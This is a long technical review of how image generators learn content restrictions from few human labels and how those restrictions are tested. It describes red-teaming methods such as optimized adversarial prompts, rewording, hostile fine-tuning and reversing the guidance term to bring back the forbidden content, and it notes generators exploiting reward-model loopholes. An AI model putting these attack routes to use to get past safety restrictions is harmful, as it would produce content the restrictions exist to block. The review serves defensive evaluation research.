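# How Robust Are Safety Behaviors Learned from a Few Hundred Human Judgments?

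## Content restrictions in image generators and how they are tested

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, or prompt, into a picture. Generators such as Stable Diffusion learned from very large collections of captioned web pictures that include nudity, gore, hateful symbols and the faces of real people. They can reproduce all of this, sometimes when the user didn't ask for it. Developers therefore add restrictions, which are learned or added behaviors that keep a model from producing a given kind of content.

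Some methods teach an image generator a restriction from fewer than a thousand human judgments of its own output, and sometimes from only a few dozen. Collecting so few judgments is quick and cheap, so these methods are attractive if the restriction holds. Whether it holds depends a good deal on where in the generator it is applied and on who is trying to get past it. Published results also depend, more than they should, on how the testers decided that an image was unsafe.

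### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to undo deliberate corruption of real data (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*). During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, much like static on an old television, and a neural network predicts that noise. Training minimizes the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. The trained network can make any noisy image slightly cleaner, so generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, commonly for fifty steps in experiments. Different starting noise, which researchers control with a number called the seed, gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a restriction can hold with one seed and fail with another.

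*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the three main parts of Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder compresses pictures into a small grid of numbers, a denoising network works on that grid, and the autoencoder expands the finished grid back into pixels. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. In early versions, the text encoder comes from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

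The text influences the image through cross-attention. At every denoising step, many layers of the denoising network compute a match score between each location in the grid and each text vector. A softmax function turns each location's scores into weights that sum to one, and the network adds the weighted mix of text information to that location's state. This is how "red" in "a red car under a gray sky" mostly colors the car.

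The sampler then exaggerates the effect of the text, a trick called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler uses

noise estimate = empty + *w* × (prompted − empty)

with *w* often set to 7.5. Several restrictions reuse this arithmetic and add a term that points away from the forbidden content.

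Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX process text and image in a joint attention operation (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *TEA*). These models also add a larger text encoder called T5. Much of the research still tests Stable Diffusion v1.4, from 2022, and many methods edit components that the newer models lack.

### Where a restriction can sit

A developer can intervene at six points between collecting the training pictures and delivering a finished one.

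- Training data. The developer removes unwanted pictures before training. Web-scale collections are hard to clean completely, and a gap found later means training again, at a cost that Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, put at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- Prompt check. A word list or a separate model screens the prompt before generation starts.
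- Text conditioning. The developer retrains the text encoder, or edits its vectors for each request. Farashah and colleagues retrain only the encoder, which takes about five seconds on one data-center chip.
- Generator weights. Further training, or a direct algebraic edit, changes the denoising network itself.
- Sampling process. The weights stay as they are, and an extra term at each denoising step pushes the picture away from the unwanted content.
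- Check of the finished image. A separate model scores the picture and blocks it if the score is bad. Stable Diffusion's own filter works from 20 sensitive concepts, according to Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*.

Classifier filters check prompts and finished images. Concept erasure changes the text conditioning or the generator weights so that the model no longer depicts a named concept. Methods that learn restrictions from few labels apply them at different points. Yoon and colleagues' censored sampling adds a small model trained on human verdicts to the sampling process, while Human Feedback Inversion condenses people's rankings of images into a learned text embedding that guides concept removal.

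Where a restriction sits largely determines who can remove it. A company that runs the generator on its own servers controls all six points, and commercial services use several checks together. In September 2026, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues asked a GPT-based image service to de-identify a photograph of a celebrity (*VisualErase*, 2026). The service rejected the first request at its output check and a reworded one at its input check.

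Someone who downloads the weights can run the generator without prompt checks, image checks or sampling terms, because these are extra code around it. The downloaded file contains only the effects of the training data and of changes to the weights, including the text encoder's. So censored sampling, however well it works against prompts, gives no protection against someone who has the weights and chooses not to use it.

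### Labels and reward models

A label is one person's judgment of one output, such as "allowed" or "not allowed", or one person's ranking of several outputs. The label budget is the number of labels used to teach a restriction, excluding those used only to evaluate it.

Nobody can judge every picture by hand, so many methods train a reward model, a small network that takes an image and estimates how likely it is to be allowed. Training adjusts the network until its estimates agree with the labels. It can then score any number of images with little computation, and a sampler can compute which small change to a half-finished picture would raise the score. But Lamba and colleagues warn that a generator optimized hard against a reward model can find images that score well without being any better. Such loopholes are probably more common when there are few labels.

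Labels are scarce mainly because human annotation is slow and needs supervision. For *ImageReward* (2023), a general reward model for image quality, trained annotators worked for two months to compare 136,892 pairs of images covering 8,878 prompts, and inspectors double-checked their work. Labeling harmful content also requires someone to look at it, and Qu and colleagues did all their own annotation to avoid exposing anyone else.

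*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the usual point of comparison for small labeling budgets. In that study, people labeled 27,528 images, generated from 2,700 prompts, as good or bad matches to their prompts. Yoon and colleagues compare those 27,528 labels with their own budget, which stayed under 100 labels in most setups.

The comparison makes the small budget look somewhat more impressive than it is, because the tasks differ. Lee and colleagues wanted Stable Diffusion to get counts, colors and backgrounds right, which it did badly. Raters accepted only 34% of the original images when the prompt specified just a number of objects. A restriction only has to suppress part of what the model already does, so it can reasonably be expected to need fewer labels. But that is little evidence about whether a few dozen labels are enough when a user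 is trying to get around the restriction. If one image in ten shows the unwanted content, 100 labeled images include about ten examples of it, and the reward model has to extrapolate to every variety missing from those ten.

### Who is trying to get past the restriction

Studies test robustness with optimized adversarial prompts, prompts reworded in ordinary language, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Fine-tuning has two rows below, one for people who want the forbidden content and one for people who don't.

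| Test | Who does it | What they know | What they may change | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized adversarial prompts | A determined user with software | White-box: the model's weights. Black-box: only the results that come back | The prompt | Many, automated |
| Rewording | A curious user, or a determined one without special tools | Only the results that come back | The wording | Usually few, by hand |
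| Hostile fine-tuning | A holder of the weights who wants the content back | The weights | The weights | As many training runs as they can afford |
| Benign fine-tuning | A customer or provider with no ill intent | Perhaps not even that a restriction exists | The weights | One ordinary update |

Software finds an optimized prompt by searching. It repeatedly alters a prompt and keeps the changes that bring the output closer to the forbidden content. The result is often a string that no person would write. A white-box attacker can calculate useful changes from the model's weights, while a black-box attacker has to rely on trial and error or reuse prompts that worked on another model. Many papers test with ready-made collections of prompts. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used four sets of 79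 to 1,000 prompts each. Shared sets make methods easier to compare, but they are a weaker test than a new search against the particular restriction.

Rewording needs no software. It covers synonyms, euphemism, metaphor and translation, and it is the test that most resembles what ordinary users do.

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a restricted model's harmful output changes after benign fine-tuning. It defines an "unintentional attacker" as someone who fine-tunes the model on harmless data, with a standard training objective and no knowledge of what the developer removed. Its example is a model with nudity erased that someone later trains on classical sculpture or beach photography. The paper tests three depths of training: LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights; the cross-attention layers alone; and the whole denoising network. Many erasure studies leave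 out this kind of test. Farashah and colleagues, for example, explicitly exclude attackers who modify the weights from their threat model.

### Counting failures

The unsafe rate is the share of generated images that a human or automatic judge finds to contain the restricted content. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce such content, counted by each study's own rule.

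Studies count successful attacks differently. One may count every image as an attempt, while another counts every prompt and treats the attack as successful if any of the prompt's images is unsafe. If each image has an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, fifty images from the same prompt have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% chance of including at least one unsafe image, so the same model could have a reported success rate of 2% or 64%. For some attacks, Xiang and colleagues count a case as a success if either the ordinary prompt or its attacked version produces the restricted content.

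Human scoring is laborious. For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five annotators marked nudity in 20,000 images, 2,000 for each of ten methods (100 prompts with 20 seeds each). Most studies use automatic detectors instead. NudeNet locates exposed body parts and gives a confidence score for each. Q16 compares an image's CLIP features with two learned reference points, one for morally acceptable content and one for unacceptable. Researchers often call an image unsafe if either detector flags it.

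Qu and colleagues tested the detectors Q16 and NudeNet on about 10,000 human-labeled images. Together, the two reached an F1 score of 0.665 over the categories they cover. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that the detector flags), and a perfect detector scores 1. Q16 does not cover sexual content. NudeNet scored 0.650 on real photographs and 0.596 on AI-generated images, and it often missed nudity in a painterly style. These results are from 2024, but papers from 2026 still use both detectors.

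More recent work has found that detectors also raise many false alarms. Xiang and colleagues attacked their own restricted model on 118 cases, and NudeNet flagged 36 of them. Under their stricter rule, none showed recognizable nudity. The false alarms included male torsos, armor and puppets. Farashah and colleagues scored the same set of images from unmodified FLUX with two tools. NudeNet rated 67.9% of the images unsafe, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained for safety ratings, rated 11.5% unsafe.

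A broken generator can also be mistaken for a safe one. Kil and colleagues found that NudeNet and Q16 frequently classify meaningless noise as safe, so they had a vision-language model sort images into safe, partial violation, full violation and not relevant. One erasure method, RECE, produced no full violations on 79 adversarial prompts, but 45.6% of its images were not relevant to the request.

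Even studies that use the same detector configure it differently. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and belly, at a confidence threshold of 0.6. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts only four, all sexual or anal, at 0.7. A barefoot woman in a summer dress can therefore count as "nudity" under the first rule but not the second. *SHIFT* (2026) also counts nine body parts, as well as anything Q16 flags.

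The human check in *SPQR* shows what a reasonably good detector can and cannot support. Three annotators labeled 250 images as safe or unsafe, across nudity, violence, weapons, brutality and blood, and Alam and colleagues compared the majority vote with the combined verdict of NudeNet and LlavaGuard. The average F1 over the five categories (the "macro F1") was 0.87. The detectors flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. If those error rates carry over to other images, then

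measured rate = 0.89 × true rate + 0.10 × (1 − true rate).

Automatic detectors measure a true unsafe rate of 50% as 49.5%, but a true rate of 2% as 11.6%, mostly because of false alarms. Automatic scores are therefore least reliable for the restrictions that work best. Before-and-after comparisons are more reliable. If fine-tuning does not change the detectors' error rates, the constant part of the error cancels and the measured change is 79% of the true change.

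Deciding whether an image is unsafe still takes judgment after the detector is replaced. The vision-language model of Kil and colleagues agreed with people on 82.6% of images overall but only 70% for harassment. People also disagree with each other. Agreement among the annotators in *UnsafeBench* was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The choice of judge can also change how the methods rank. With NudeNet as judge, one optimized-prompt attack succeeded against *VisualErase* in 30.5% of cases and against an earlier method, STEREO, in 25.4%. Under the stricter rule of Xiang and colleagues, both rates are zero, and the rate for ESD, an erasure method from 2023, falls from 76.1% to 5.6%. Their rule is defensible, but it counts strong blur as successful suppression and missed 4 of the 19 explicit images in the set they used to tune it, so the zero rates probably understate the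 attack's success slightly.

Rates from different studies therefore can't be ranked against each other, and small differences within a single study are also suspect. When Kil and colleagues ran their nudity tests three times, the standard deviation for one method reached 4.8 percentage points.

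## Image restrictions learned from tens or hundreds of labels

Censored sampling and Human Feedback Inversion each teach an image generator a restriction from fewer than a thousand labels. Censored sampling steers each image as it forms, while Human Feedback Inversion guides a change to the generator's weights. On their best tasks, both reduce the share of unwanted images to about 1% or lower. However, the methods' developers reported these results themselves, and neither paper reports testing its method against an attack.

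### How censored sampling works

A person looks through a batch of the generator's ordinary output and clicks every picture that shows the unwanted feature. The rest count as allowed. These labels train the reward model, which gives each picture *x* a rating *r*(*x*) from 0 (unwanted) to 1 (allowed). Yoon and colleagues then aim to draw pictures from a new distribution:

censored(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × *r*(*x*)

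Here *p*(*x*) is how likely the original generator is to produce *x*. A picture rated 0.95 keeps almost all of its original weight, while one rated 0.01 loses almost all of it. The relative frequencies of clearly allowed pictures barely change, so in principle the generator keeps its variety.

The sampler approximates this distribution with a small change to each denoising step. A diffusion model follows the slope of the log-probability, which is the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more likely. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the slope for the censored distribution is the old slope plus the slope of log *r*. For the noise estimate, this gives

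new estimate = old estimate − *ω* × √(1 − *α*) × ∇ log *r*(*x*)

The last term, ∇ log *r*(*x*), is the direction in which the log of the picture's rating rises fastest, and √(1 − *α*) is the amount of noise in the picture at that step. The guidance weight *ω* scales the adjustment. A weight of 1 approximates the distribution above, and a larger weight acts roughly as if *r* were raised to the power *ω*. Relative to a picture rated 1, a picture rated 0.5 has its probability cut to a half at *ω* = 1 and to a sixteenth at *ω* = 4, the value that Yoon and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion.

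Half-finished pictures are mostly noise, and an ordinary image classifier can't classify them. For handwritten digits and photographs of fish, the team trained reward models on copies of the labeled pictures with noise added. For the other tasks, they used the generator's noise estimate at each step to predict the finished picture, had the reward model rate that prediction, and computed the rating's gradient back through it. This shortcut has no mathematical guarantee, but it let the team build the reward model from an existing image classifier.

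Two further techniques strengthen the guidance without more labels. Backward guidance improves the rating of the guessed picture in five small steps before generation continues. Recurrence adds noise back and repeats the denoising step, four times in these experiments. Both slow generation, and they account for a good part of the final results. On Stable Diffusion, recurrence cut the share of unwanted images from 3.86% to 1.24%.

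### Stretching a small number of labels

To make the most of scarce unwanted examples, Yoon and colleagues train five reward models. Each is trained on all the unwanted pictures and a different random selection of the same number of allowed ones. The sampler multiplies the five ratings together, so a picture needs a high rating from every model. Training also penalizes an error on an unwanted picture 10 to 50 times as heavily as an error on an allowed one.

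Before recurrence, 3.86% of the Stable Diffusion images were unwanted with the ensemble, compared with 7.10% with one of its members alone, at five times the guidance weight to compensate. With a single model trained on all the ensemble's labeled pictures, 7.95% were unwanted, so training one model on more allowed pictures didn't help.

When most of the output is unwanted, the team instead collects labels in rounds. The restricted generator makes a new batch, a person labels it, and the team retrains the reward model on all the labels so far. Later labels therefore cover cases that the current restriction still misses. On the fish photographs, three rounds of ten unwanted and ten allowed pictures cut the share showing a human face from 68.6% to 17.8%, then 7.5%, then 2.2%. Collecting the same number of labeled pictures all at once left faces in 6.8% of the output.

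A developer could use the same loop to incorporate whatever an attacker discovers, but this takes more work once failures are rare. Yoon and colleagues estimate that on their other tasks, finding about ten more unwanted pictures in a second round could require reviewing about 1,000 allowed ones.

The harder tasks also depend on transfer learning, which means starting from a network that has already learned something related. The team took ResNet18, a classifier trained on the large labeled photo collection ImageNet, replaced its final layer and retrained the whole network on their own labels. When they instead started from random weights on the bedroom task, the reward model fit its training pictures well but correctly classified only 71% of new unwanted pictures and 43% of new allowed ones. With that model, 15.7% of the generated bedrooms were broken, no better than the 12.6% without any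 restriction. The network with random starting weights also had a different design and worked on noisy pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transfer learning. But it suggests that a few minutes of labeling are enough only because ResNet18 had already learned from a very large number of photographs labeled by other people.

### The five tasks

| Task | Labels | Labeling time | Unwanted before | Unwanted after |
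|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevens with a crossbar, in a generator of handwritten digits | About 100 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Stock-photo watermarks on churches | 30 unwanted examples | About 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Human faces in photographs of tench, a fish | Three rounds of 10 unwanted and 10 allowed | At most 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| "Broken" bedrooms, such as rooms with distorted beds or walls | About 900 | About 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
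| Stray text in Stable Diffusion v1.4 | About 600 | At most 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

The number of human judgments is somewhat larger than the claim of "under 100 labels in most setups" suggests, because that claim seems to count only the pictures that train one reward model. Someone also had to judge the pictures that weren't used for training. Finding 30 watermarked churches at a rate of 11.4% requires judging about 260 pictures. The later rounds on the fish photographs must also have involved more than 20 pictures each, since faces were fairly rare by then. The totals probably range from about 100 to about 900 judgments, which is still very few by the standards of the field.

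Yoon and colleagues measured each rate by hand-labeling five sets of 500 images (1,000 for the fish). Evaluation therefore took thousands of labels, which they list as a limitation of the method.

They also compared censored sampling, which guides generation, with rejection sampling, which generates pictures normally and filters out those with low ratings. Both methods used the same labels. On the fish task, with the reward model from the first round, 17.8% of guided images had faces, compared with 32.0% of filtered images at a rating threshold of 0.5 and 29.8% at 0.8. Filtering also discarded more than 70% of the generated images. The averages at the 0.5 threshold imply that the reward model let through about 13% of the pictures with faces and rejected nearly 40% of those without.

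The bedroom results are less one-sided. Filtering left 4.16% or 2.30% of images broken, depending on the threshold. Guidance with the ensemble left 4.56% broken on its own and 1.36% when combined with backward guidance and recurrence. So plain guidance was no better than the filter, and the advantage came from the extra computation at each step. However, at the stricter threshold the filter discarded 44% of the images, most of which were fine. A developer could also guide the generation and then filter the images, but the paper gives no results for that combination.

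### What the tasks leave out

None of the five tasks involved harmful content. Yoon and colleagues labeled the images themselves, and they argue that outside raters were unnecessary because the criteria were concrete. That is reasonable for judging whether a seven has a crossbar, but it would not be for sexual or violent imagery, because careful people disagree about many of those cases.

The paper opens with the example of generators that produce unrequested nudity, but its experiments never try to suppress it. The omission is a little odd, because nudity appeared in the Stable Diffusion samples. According to their captions, the authors blacked out parts of undressed bodies in both the original and the restricted output. The reward model had been trained to detect stray text, so it had no basis for penalizing nudity.

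The definitions were narrow too. For the churches, an image counted as unwanted if it showed the logo or web address of one agency, Shutterstock. Watermarks from other companies were too rare to include, so they counted as allowed. This is sensible in a demonstration but would be a serious gap in a safety restriction, because an attacker would look for rare varieties missing from the labels.

An appendix describes a partial remedy. The team took 30 screenshots of watermarked churches from Shutterstock's website instead of waiting for the generator to produce unwanted pictures. With a reward model trained on these screenshots, 1.4% of images still had watermarks, compared with 0.76% under the ordinary procedure. A developer could use the same approach for content that the generator rarely produces by itself but that a determined user might get it to produce.

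The biggest gap is probably that no experiment used a prompt requesting what the restriction suppressed. Four of the five generators took no text prompt, and the Stable Diffusion experiment used only "A photo of a human", which doesn't ask for text. Multiplying by *r*(*x*) lowers the odds of an unwanted picture without ruling it out. Going from 23.7% to 1.24% divides the odds by about 25. If another prompt made 90% of the pictures unwanted and the reward model separated good from bad equally well, the same division would leave about 27% unwanted. The real sampler only approximates the formula, so it could do better or worse.

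### Human Feedback Inversion

Most methods that remove a concept from a generator identify it with a word, such as "nudity". A single word is a poor match for what people object to. "Nudity" may cover a classical painting that most people would accept and miss a clothed but plainly sexual pose. In *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) replace the word with a concept learned from human labels.

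Stable Diffusion v1.4 first generates 1,000 images from simple prompts containing the target concept, and people label some of them. A small network on top of CLIP's image features learns from these labels, then scores all 1,000 images. A high score means the concept is strongly present, whereas ratings in censored sampling run in the opposite direction.

The program keeps the 50 highest-scoring images and condenses them into one artificial word using textual inversion, a technique that searches for a text vector that makes the generator reproduce a given set of pictures. The artificial word represents the pictures that people found most objectionable, and most existing removal methods can use it in place of "nudity".

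Kim and colleagues pair the token with a training method of their own, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion or SDD. (SDD is older than the token, and Kil and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on it by the same group.) SDD minimizes

‖ noise estimate with the token − noise estimate with no prompt ‖²

and holds the second estimate fixed while it adjusts the first. The generator gradually learns to treat the token as if the user had typed nothing. This avoids having to choose a replacement for the concept, which is difficult for something as diffuse as nudity or violence.

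The training pictures come from a second copy of the generator, whose weights are a slow running average of the first copy's. The second copy makes them in response to the token, so they contain whatever the training has not yet removed. Training runs for 1,500 steps and changes only the cross-attention layers. At the end, the developer keeps the averaged copy, which has the restriction in its weights.

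### How many labels it used

For nudity, five people gave 650 responses on 450 different images within three hours. Following written guidelines, they marked each image with all, some, or none of five labels. Exposed body parts counted as nudity, as did covered ones in an unsafe or sexual context, but not covered ones in an ordinary setting such as a beach. The team discarded images that the annotators marked as weird or low in quality. Agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.50 on one common scale and 0.67 on another (on both, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which is about what one would expect for this kind of material.

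For artists' styles and for images of bleeding, people ranked five images at a time. A standard statistical model turned the rankings into scores. In this model, the probability that a person ranks one image above another depends on the difference between the two images' scores.

Kim and colleagues report using 200 labeled images per artist in one place and 400 in another. Based on the appendix, "400 images" is probably a slip for 400 pairwise comparisons. Each ranking covers five images and yields ten pairs, so the 40 rankings reported per artist come to 200 images or 400 pairs. If each ranking counts as one label, the budget is 40 labels per artist.

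### What the human labels add

The main nudity test used 5,000 images from prompts that combined a country's name with the word "body". Kim and colleagues scored them with NudeNet's classifier and detector. The classifier judges whether the whole image is unsafe, including suggestive pictures without exposed skin, and the detector looks for five kinds of exposed body part. Ablations, which remove one ingredient at a time, help separate the effect of the labels from that of using a learned token. In one, the researchers built the token from randomly chosen images from the same pool and ignored the human scores.

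| Version of the generator | Judged unsafe | Exposed body parts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 74.18% | 32.14% |
| SDD with the word "nudity" | 2.78% | 0.60% |
| SDD with a token from unlabeled images | 2.02% | 0.36% |
| SDD with a token from labeled images | 0.28% | 0.32% |

SDD, which uses no labels, removes most of the unsafe images. Adding the labels then cuts the number of unsafe images by the broader measure from about 101 to 14 out of 5,000. On the narrower measure, which counts images with exposed body parts, the number falls only from 18 to 16. The paper doesn't report how much these counts vary across training runs, so a difference of two images could easily be noise.

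The guidelines may partly explain this pattern. The label "nudity" already describes bare skin fairly well, but the annotators also marked sexualized images as unsafe when no bare skin was visible. Human judgment seems to have mainly added these images to the concept.

The team found the same pattern when it gave the token to eight other removal methods. The token lowered the unsafe rate for seven of the eight but raised the rate of exposed body parts for six. With SLD, a method that steers generation away from a concept, the unsafe rate fell from 58.1% to 43.0% while exposed body parts rose from 9.8% to 15.6%. With UCE, which edits the weights directly, the unsafe rate fell from 32.3% to 14.8% and exposed body parts rose from 7.4% to 9.3%. In these cases, a developer who cared mostly about explicit nudity would have done better with the plain word.

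It is also unclear whether the labels had to come from people. Where the two could be compared, the reward model trained on human labels agreed fairly well with NudeNet. Given one image that NudeNet classifies as nude and one that it doesn't, the reward model ranks them in the same order about 88% of the time. The ablation doesn't include the obvious control of letting NudeNet pick the 50 images. NudeNet also did the final scoring, so the paper has no human count of how many images were still unsafe.

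The restriction reduced general image quality only slightly. On 10,000 ordinary captions, FID, the usual measure of distance from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 16.6 to 17.0, and the images matched their captions slightly less well. Kim and colleagues give no separate figure for harmless images close to the boundary, such as people in swimwear, where over-blocking is most likely.

The 0.28% figure is also by far the method's best result. For bleeding, the team tested with the "shocking" prompts from I2P, a collection of 4,703 user-written prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The detector Q16 flagged 65.8% of the original model's images, 30.8% after SDD with the word "bleeding", and 23.4% after SDD with the token. Q16 raises many false alarms, so the true rate is probably lower. For artists' styles, a CLIP-based classifier choosing among ten painters still recognized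 van Gogh in 9.5% of images prompted for his style, which is about chance, and Edward Hopper in 19.8% of images prompted for Hopper's.

### D3PO used about ten thousand judgments

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes D3PO, which may look like another method that needs few labels. It trains the image generator directly on human comparisons, without a reward model. When a person prefers one image to another, training makes each denoising step that led to the preferred image more likely, and each step that led to the other image less likely, relative to a reference copy of the generator. The method turns one judgment into twenty training examples by making the crude assumption that every step toward the preferred image was itself better.

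D3PO's safety experiment used about 10,000 human judgments of whether an image was safe, collected over ten rounds of 1,000 images each. One person labeled the images and another checked the labels. Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated the images from 14 suggestive phrases. Yang and colleagues report that the trained model consistently produced safe images, and they plot the safety rate over the course of training. This is evidence about what thousands of labels can do on a narrow set of prompts, so it can't support the claim that a few hundred are enough.

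### Newer methods with few human labels or none

Since 2025, much of the work on guidance has moved away from asking people for labels. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar, 2025) steers generation much as censored sampling does, but uses CLIP for the signal. The user writes down the concepts to avoid, and the program measures how closely its guess at the final picture matches each one. It corrects the picture only when the match passes a threshold, partly because the signal is unreliable for pictures that are nowhere near the concept. The user can change the restriction by writing a few words instead of providing a few hundred labels. However, the restriction is again limited by how well those words describe what to avoid, which is the problem Human Feedback Inversion was meant to solve.

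*Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (2025) starts from a set of unwanted images and needs no training. The idea follows from a simple identity. Any noisy picture could have come from a safe original or an unsafe one, so the generator's best guess at the original is a weighted average of a safe guess and an unsafe guess. If *q* is the probability that the original was unsafe, rearranging the average gives

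safe guess = ordinary guess + *q*/(1 − *q*) × (ordinary guess − unsafe guess)

The sampler estimates the unsafe guess from the example images and moves away from it. The push is close to zero for a harmless image and grows as the image starts to resemble the examples. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), which extends the idea to models that generate text, explains that the method assumes safe data far outnumber unsafe data. People still have to use their judgment to choose the example images, much as they did with the 30 watermark screenshots.

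In this literature, "minimal" human feedback can still mean tens of thousands of labels. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for 50,000 human comparisons, about 6% of the 851,293 in the full dataset. The generator then adds to these by ranking its own new images. The benchmarks measure how much people like the images, so the results provide little evidence about restrictions.

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, go furthest in removing people from the process. They write short descriptions of safe and unsafe content, turn them into vectors, and take the difference between the average safe and average unsafe vectors as a "safety direction". During training, the generator makes several images for each prompt, and a reward measures how well each image matches the prompt. If the prompt is unsafe, the program shifts the prompt's vector in the safe direction,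 so an image scores well by matching a safer version of the request. No one labels images as safe or unsafe. Human preferences still influence the reward indirectly, because the vectors come from a model designed to predict which pictures people like.

Kumar and colleagues trained mostly on nudity prompts and tested on I2P. NudeNet's count of exposed body parts fell from 646 to 31. The share of images that Q16 flagged as inappropriate, across seven kinds of harm, fell from 48.9% to 18.1%, even though six of the seven had little to do with nudity. A variant that used only the unsafe descriptions lowered the body-part count further, to 15, but Q16 still flagged 33.4% of its images. Image quality got worse, with FID rising from 37.4 to 52.3, which the team attributes to training on synthetic images. The method uses computation to reduce the need for labels, and a full training run took about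 72 chip-hours, or roughly nine hours on eight data-center chips.

The same comparison includes SafetyDPO, a 2025 method that trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected images. On the same prompts, the model it trained generated images with 425 exposed body parts. That model started from a different version of Stable Diffusion, which could explain part of the gap between the two methods.

### The record of direct attacks

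The papers on censored sampling, Human Feedback Inversion and D3PO report no tests with optimized adversarial prompts, white-box or black-box, so they give no attack success rate. They also report no fine-tuning of the restricted generator afterward to see whether the content comes back, although later fine-tuning studies do include SDD.

| Method | Human labels | Where the restriction sits | Hardest prompts in its own tests |
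|---|---|---|---|
| Censored sampling | About 100 to 900 | Sampling process | "A photo of a human", which doesn't request the unwanted text |
| Human Feedback Inversion with SDD | 650 for nudity, 40 rankings per artist | Generator weights | User-written prompts known to produce shocking images |
| D3PO | About 10,000 | Generator weights | 14 suggestive phrases |

The bleeding test of Kim and colleagues comes closest to an attack. They compare the I2P prompts to adversarial attacks because users had shared prompts that got harmful images past Stable Diffusion's built-in filter. But those users were working against the original model, and nobody had rewritten the prompts after seeing how the restricted model responded. Even without such rewriting, Q16 flagged 23.4% of the restricted model's images. Kim and colleagues also show sample images from two explicit prompts they found on a prompt-sharing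 site. The samples look much safer than those from competing methods, but Kim and colleagues give no success rate.

Newer methods are tested against attacks more often. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, includes adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that searches for wording that brings back a removed concept. The paper notes that different studies use different versions of the Ring-A-Bell prompts and that the official set is harder, which explains some of the disagreement between published results. It compares its method with eight others, but not with censored sampling, Human Feedback Inversion or D3PO. The tables in *SafeDiffusion-R1* also omit all three.

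Kumar and colleagues tested robustness in other ways. The unsafe score fell close to zero with all nine sampling procedures they tried. They also tried synonyms, negations and prompts stripped to keywords, but for those they measured how the prompt's vector moved rather than what images the generator produced, so the result doesn't directly show whether rewording a request bypasses the restriction. Their main experiments include no optimized attack.

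Results for word-based concept removal can't replace tests of censored sampling, because censored sampling's reward model scores the image and doesn't take the prompt as input. A strange string of characters that gets past an edited text encoder therefore has no special advantage here, which is a strength of the method. The attacker has to find a prompt that either produces unwanted images the reward model rates as allowed or pulls toward the content more strongly than the guidance pushes away. The first may not be very difficult when the reward model has been trained on only ten to a hundred unwanted examples, but this is a guess. Someone could test it with fairly little effort by training a reward model on a few hundred nudity labels and running an existing attack against it.

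Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also steer a generator toward the content it was built to avoid. An attacker with the reward model would only need to reverse the sign of the guidance term. Yoon and colleagues consider the added risk small, because guidance can only bring out what the generator can already make.

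## What a few hundred labels can teach and what they can prove

Without direct attacks on censored sampling, calculation is the best available way to estimate its robustness. The calculations below apply textbook probability to the rates that Yoon and colleagues measured, and they are this report's own unless a source is named.

### Varieties missing from the labels

Suppose one variety makes up 1% of the unwanted images that a generator produces. The probability that a random set of 100 unwanted examples includes none of that variety is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. It rises to 0.74 with 30 examples, as in the watermark task, and to 0.90 with the 10 used for crossed sevens. About 300 unwanted examples are needed for a 95% chance of including the variety at least once. In the Stable Diffusion task, where 23.7% of images were unwanted, someone would have to judge about 1,260 images to find that many.

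The 1% describes ordinary output. A user who asks for the rare variety by name may get it nearly every time.

Labeling in rounds improves the odds of finding the missing variety. If the first restriction removes 95% of the unwanted images of familiar varieties and none of the missing one, the missing variety then makes up 17% of the unwanted images that remain. Ten new unwanted examples would include it with probability 0.84, compared with 0.10 for ten more from the unrestricted generator. But unwanted images are now scarcer, so finding ten takes about 550 judgments instead of about 40. Rounds therefore help most while failures are still common, as they were in the fish task, where three rounds cut the odds of a face about three times as far as a single batch of the same size.

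Another option is active learning, in which software chooses what people label next. It usually picks the items the current model is least sure about. That rule can fail badly here, because the model may be confidently wrong about a kind of item it has never seen. *DEUCE* (2025) traces this "missed cluster effect" to 2006 work on text classification.

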